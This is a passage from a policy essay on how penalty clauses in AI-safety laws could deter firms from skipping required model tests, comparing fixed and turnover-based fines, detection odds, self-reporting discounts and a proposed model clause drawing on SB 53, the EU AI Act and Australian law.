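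| C | $15 million, short by $185 million | $150 million, short by $1.85 billion | $12 billion, enough | $11.2 million |
| D | $30 million, short by $170 million | $1.8 billion, short by $200 million | $12 billion, enough | $15 million |

Indexing the $1 million fine to inflation preserves $256,000 of purchasing power over ten years, but the fine is still $199 million short of the break-even fine for the smallest of the three firms. Counting each day as a separate violation, as the FRONTIER Act would, helps far more, although the maximum fine would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to reach the break-even fine for the two larger firms.

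California's actual law deters the laboratory even less than clause A does. The statute, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents. But the attorney general can fine only developers above the law's revenue threshold, so the laboratory can't be fined for neglecting these duties.

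Under clause C, the fast grower's penalty ceiling is $50 million less than its gain, so the firm would profit even if the regulator caught every violation. If the regulator waited one more day, the new financial year would begin and the ceiling would rise to $1.8 billion, based on the $60 billion.

Clause D allows that $1.8 billion at once, which is 90% of the fast grower's break-even fine. The firm gains a third of 1% of its turnover, and dividing by a 10% chance of detection gives a break-even fine of 3.33% of turnover, slightly more than the clause's 3% rate. The fine stays at 90% of break-even as the firm grows, provided the gain grows with sales. If both rise 10% a year for ten years, the break-even fine reaches $5.19 billion and clause D allows $4.67 billion. Clause C allows $4.24 billion, or 82% of the break-even fine, so at that growth rate it does almost as well as clause D.

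The laboratory saves 2% of its yearly spending by skipping the test, so a fine would have to be 20% of its spending to deter it. For the conglomerate, by contrast, clauses C and D both allow a fine six times as large as necessary, because most of its turnover comes from other businesses.

### The same clauses with better detection

If the regulator catches half of all violations, the break-even fines fall to a fifth of their former size.

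| Clause | Laboratory (needs $40 million) | Fast grower (needs $400 million) | Conglomerate (needs $400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Short by $39 million | Short by $399 million | Short by $399 million |
| C | Short by $25 million | Short by $250 million | Enough |
| D | Short by $10 million | Enough | Enough |

Dividing a firm's gain by its ceiling gives the lowest chance of detection at which the ceiling deters. Under clause D this is 1.7% for the conglomerate, 11% for the fast grower and 67% for the laboratory. The conglomerate fits the view of Darapaneni and colleagues that detection matters most, since its ceiling is ample and deterrence fails only if the chance of detection is too low. The laboratory under clause C does not fit this view, because its $15 million ceiling is below its $20 million gain, so even certain detection would not deter it.

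These figures assume that the regulator imposes the maximum penalty. If it imposed a quarter of that, roughly the share Meta received in its record privacy fine, clause D would deter the fast grower only if the probability of detection were at least 44%.

Australia's competition law treats the three firms more evenly than any of the four clauses. It still allows a penalty of three times the gain, but on 28 March 2026 its fixed sum doubled to A$100 million, or about US$69 million, according to White & Case's *Australia increases penalties for competition and consumer law breaches*. The laboratory's maximum would therefore be $69 million, and the fast grower's and the conglomerate's would each be $600 million. All three maximums are enough to deter at a 50% chance of detection but far too small at 10%. A multiple of ten instead of three would deter all three firms even at 10%. But nobody would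 know the maximum until the court had measured the gain, which the firm would dispute.

### What a durable clause would contain

A clause that improves on clause D might run as follows, in plain words:

1. The maximum fine is 3% of the firm's turnover or 3% of its spending on AI development, whichever is higher, and never less than $15 million.
2. Turnover and spending cover the whole corporate group. The regulator takes the highest total over four consecutive quarters, from the four that ended just before the breach to the latest four before the decision.
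3. Each January an official multiplies the original $15 million by the latest consumer price index and divides it by the index for the month in which the law passed. If the statistics agency misses a month, the official uses the most recent index. If the agency ends the series, the official names a replacement.
4. Within the maximum, the fine starts at one and a half times the firm's gain, with interest since the breach, divided by the chance of detection. The regulator publishes that chance for each type of breach.
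5. A firm that reports a breach before the regulator asks about it pays one and a quarter times its gain.
6. If the starting figure is above the maximum, the firm pays the maximum, and the regulator also orders it to hold back the model.
7. Every three years the regulator publishes new estimates of gains and detection and proposes new rates, between 3% and 10%. They take effect after six months unless legislators pass a law to stop them.

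The fallback for a missing month would have prevented the freeze in American civil penalties caused by the missing October index. The Treasury's savings-bond rules, which the regulations site CustomsMobile reproduces, also cover an index that changes in a way that harms investors. In that case, the Treasury consults the statistics agency, substitutes another index and tells the public how it will apply the new one. Over ten years, a penalty clause could need this rule as much as the one for a missing month.

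The choice of turnover period matters because cases are slow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for AI Act fines on model providers, gives the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings can extend that limit. A firm might shrink in the meantime, and using its highest four quarters of turnover stops it from gaining by waiting. Australia has moved partly in this direction. It used to count turnover over 12 months. In 2022 the government proposed counting the whole period of the breach, with a minimum of 12 months, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Australian Government Ramps Up Penalties for Competition and Consumer Law Breaches* (2022). The same reform tripled the turnover percentage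 from 10% to 30%.

Interest on the gain matters for the same reason. If the conglomerate earns 8% a year on its $200 million, it has $432 million after ten years, and a fine that ignored the interest would be less than half as large as it should be.

Even percentages need review, as Australia's 2022 change showed, but fixed sums need it more. The fixed part of Australia's maximum competition penalty has risen tenfold in eight years, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), while the rules on gain and turnover needed no change in 2026. That year's increase took three days from introduction to assent, according to dates in Australian Competition Law's *Increased penalties under CCA*. Parliaments can act quickly when they want to, but the American record suggests that few stay willing for long. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, but only of the definitions of a frontier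 model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Adding the $1 million penalty cap to that review would take almost no extra work. If the regulator's proposal took effect by default, firms wanting lower fines would have to get a law passed.

Judges have criticized dividing by the odds of detection. In a 2002 cartel case quoted in Australian Competition Law, Justice Finkelstein called choosing a figure for those odds "little more than an arbitrary exercise". The judge also pointed out that a penalty based on harm would be tiny for firms that had agreed to fix prices but not yet done so. The second criticism applies strongly to harm-based penalties for skipped safety tests, which usually harm nobody, but not to penalties based on gain, because the firm saves the money either way. The criticism about the odds is fair when a judge chooses a number alone in one case. A regulator that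 publishes its figure and evidence in advance, and revises the figure every three years, is doing something closer to what legislators do when they choose 3%.

The margin of one half in the starting fine leaves room for a discount for self-reporting. The conglomerate's starting fine is $3 billion, so keeping quiet costs it $300 million on average. Reporting costs $250 million, which is less than that but still more than the $200 million gain. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a scheme like this can deter as well as one without self-reporting at lower cost, because the authorities need not search for people who have already confessed.

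A firm might confess to a small breach to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell propose that regulators keep checking firms that report minor breaches, less often the more serious the reported breach, and impose the maximum fine on any that lied. Suppose the maximum is $3 billion, and a firm that confesses pays $300 million for skipping a test or $100 million for shortening one. The regulator should check 10% of firms that report nothing and 6.9% of those that report a shortened test, which is (300 − 100)/(3,000 − 100). A firm that skipped the test but reported shortening it would then pay $300 million on average, no less than if it had told the truth.

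At 10% detection, the discount doesn't work for the laboratory or the fast grower because their penalty ceilings are too low. Keeping quiet costs the laboratory $3 million and the fast grower $180 million on average, less than they gain. In both cases, the regulator needs the order that holds back the model. If each week of delay costs the laboratory a week's spending, about $19 million, nine weeks would make up its $170 million shortfall. For the fast grower, eight days of lost profit at a 15% margin would make up its $200 million shortfall.

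European law already provides for such orders. The Commission's procedural rules let it keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, if the matter is urgent and it finds a prima facie infringement. But it must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a skipped test leaves it without the evidence to do so. Under the model clause, the missing test is enough to justify an order.

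### Too much caution

A ceiling of $12 billion could make the conglomerate too careful. If it runs every test but still faces a 1% chance of a wrongful maximum fine, that risk costs it $120 million on average, and it might withhold a useful model to avoid the risk. Calculating the fine from the gain reduces the likely fine to $3 billion and the average cost to $30 million. Some excess caution remains, and a legislature worried about it should follow Ebrahimi and Franceschetti and respond to larger gains with more checks before it raises the rates.

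The maximum penalty also does not predict the fines that courts will impose. The explanatory memorandum for Australia's increase reserved the new maximum for "the most egregious instances of non-compliance" and left the amount to the court. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes regulators as more likely to err towards leniency. Since no system of governance can prevent every failure, they find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, and their guidance gradually softens strict duties into something close to "due diligence". That makes large fines for bad outcomes an unreliable threat. The model clause should therefore apply to steps that a firm fully controls, such as running a test or filing a report, where an honest firm can be sure it has complied.

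If a required test costs more than the harm it averts, legislators should repeal the requirement rather than lower the fine. A lower fine would also let firms skip the worthwhile tests that carry the same penalty.

### Fines that firms cannot predict

Under the AI Act, a provider with $60 billion in turnover knows only that its fine for a breach could be anywhere from zero to $1.8 billion. The Commission's procedural rules do not narrow this range, because they contain no method for calculating the fine. Under the model clause, a firm could estimate its own fine better than anyone else, because it knows what it gained and the regulator publishes everything else needed for the calculation.

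Publishing the odds is risky because the regulator may overstate them. If it announces 10% and firms know that the true figure is 5%, the conglomerate expects to pay $150 million for a $200 million gain and breaks the rule. The margin of one half covers the error only if the true figure is at least 6.7%, so the regulator should publish a figure from the low end of its estimates. Firms may also treat a predictable fine as a price, as parents did at the day-care centres in Haifa, but a firm that expects to pay more than it gains has no reason to break the rule.

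### The burden on small entrants

A start-up that spends $5 million a year on AI would face a $15 million ceiling, three times its yearly spending. Most American duties would not apply to it, because it could not afford to train a model above their computing threshold, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models also cover much smaller providers. The drafter can lower the ceiling for small firms by limiting the $15 million minimum to 15% of AI spending. The start-up's ceiling would then be $750,000. The full minimum would apply once a firm spends $100 million a year on AI, so no firm's ceiling would jump as it grows.

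Measuring size by sales would exempt the wrong firms. Safe Superintelligence had no revenue in early 2025, yet by July 2026 it had a deal with Nvidia that would increase its computing power by an "order of magnitude", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Californian legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in SB 53's findings that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future. A rule based on spending would also add little paperwork, because a private firm would need audited figures only if the regulator proposed to fine it.
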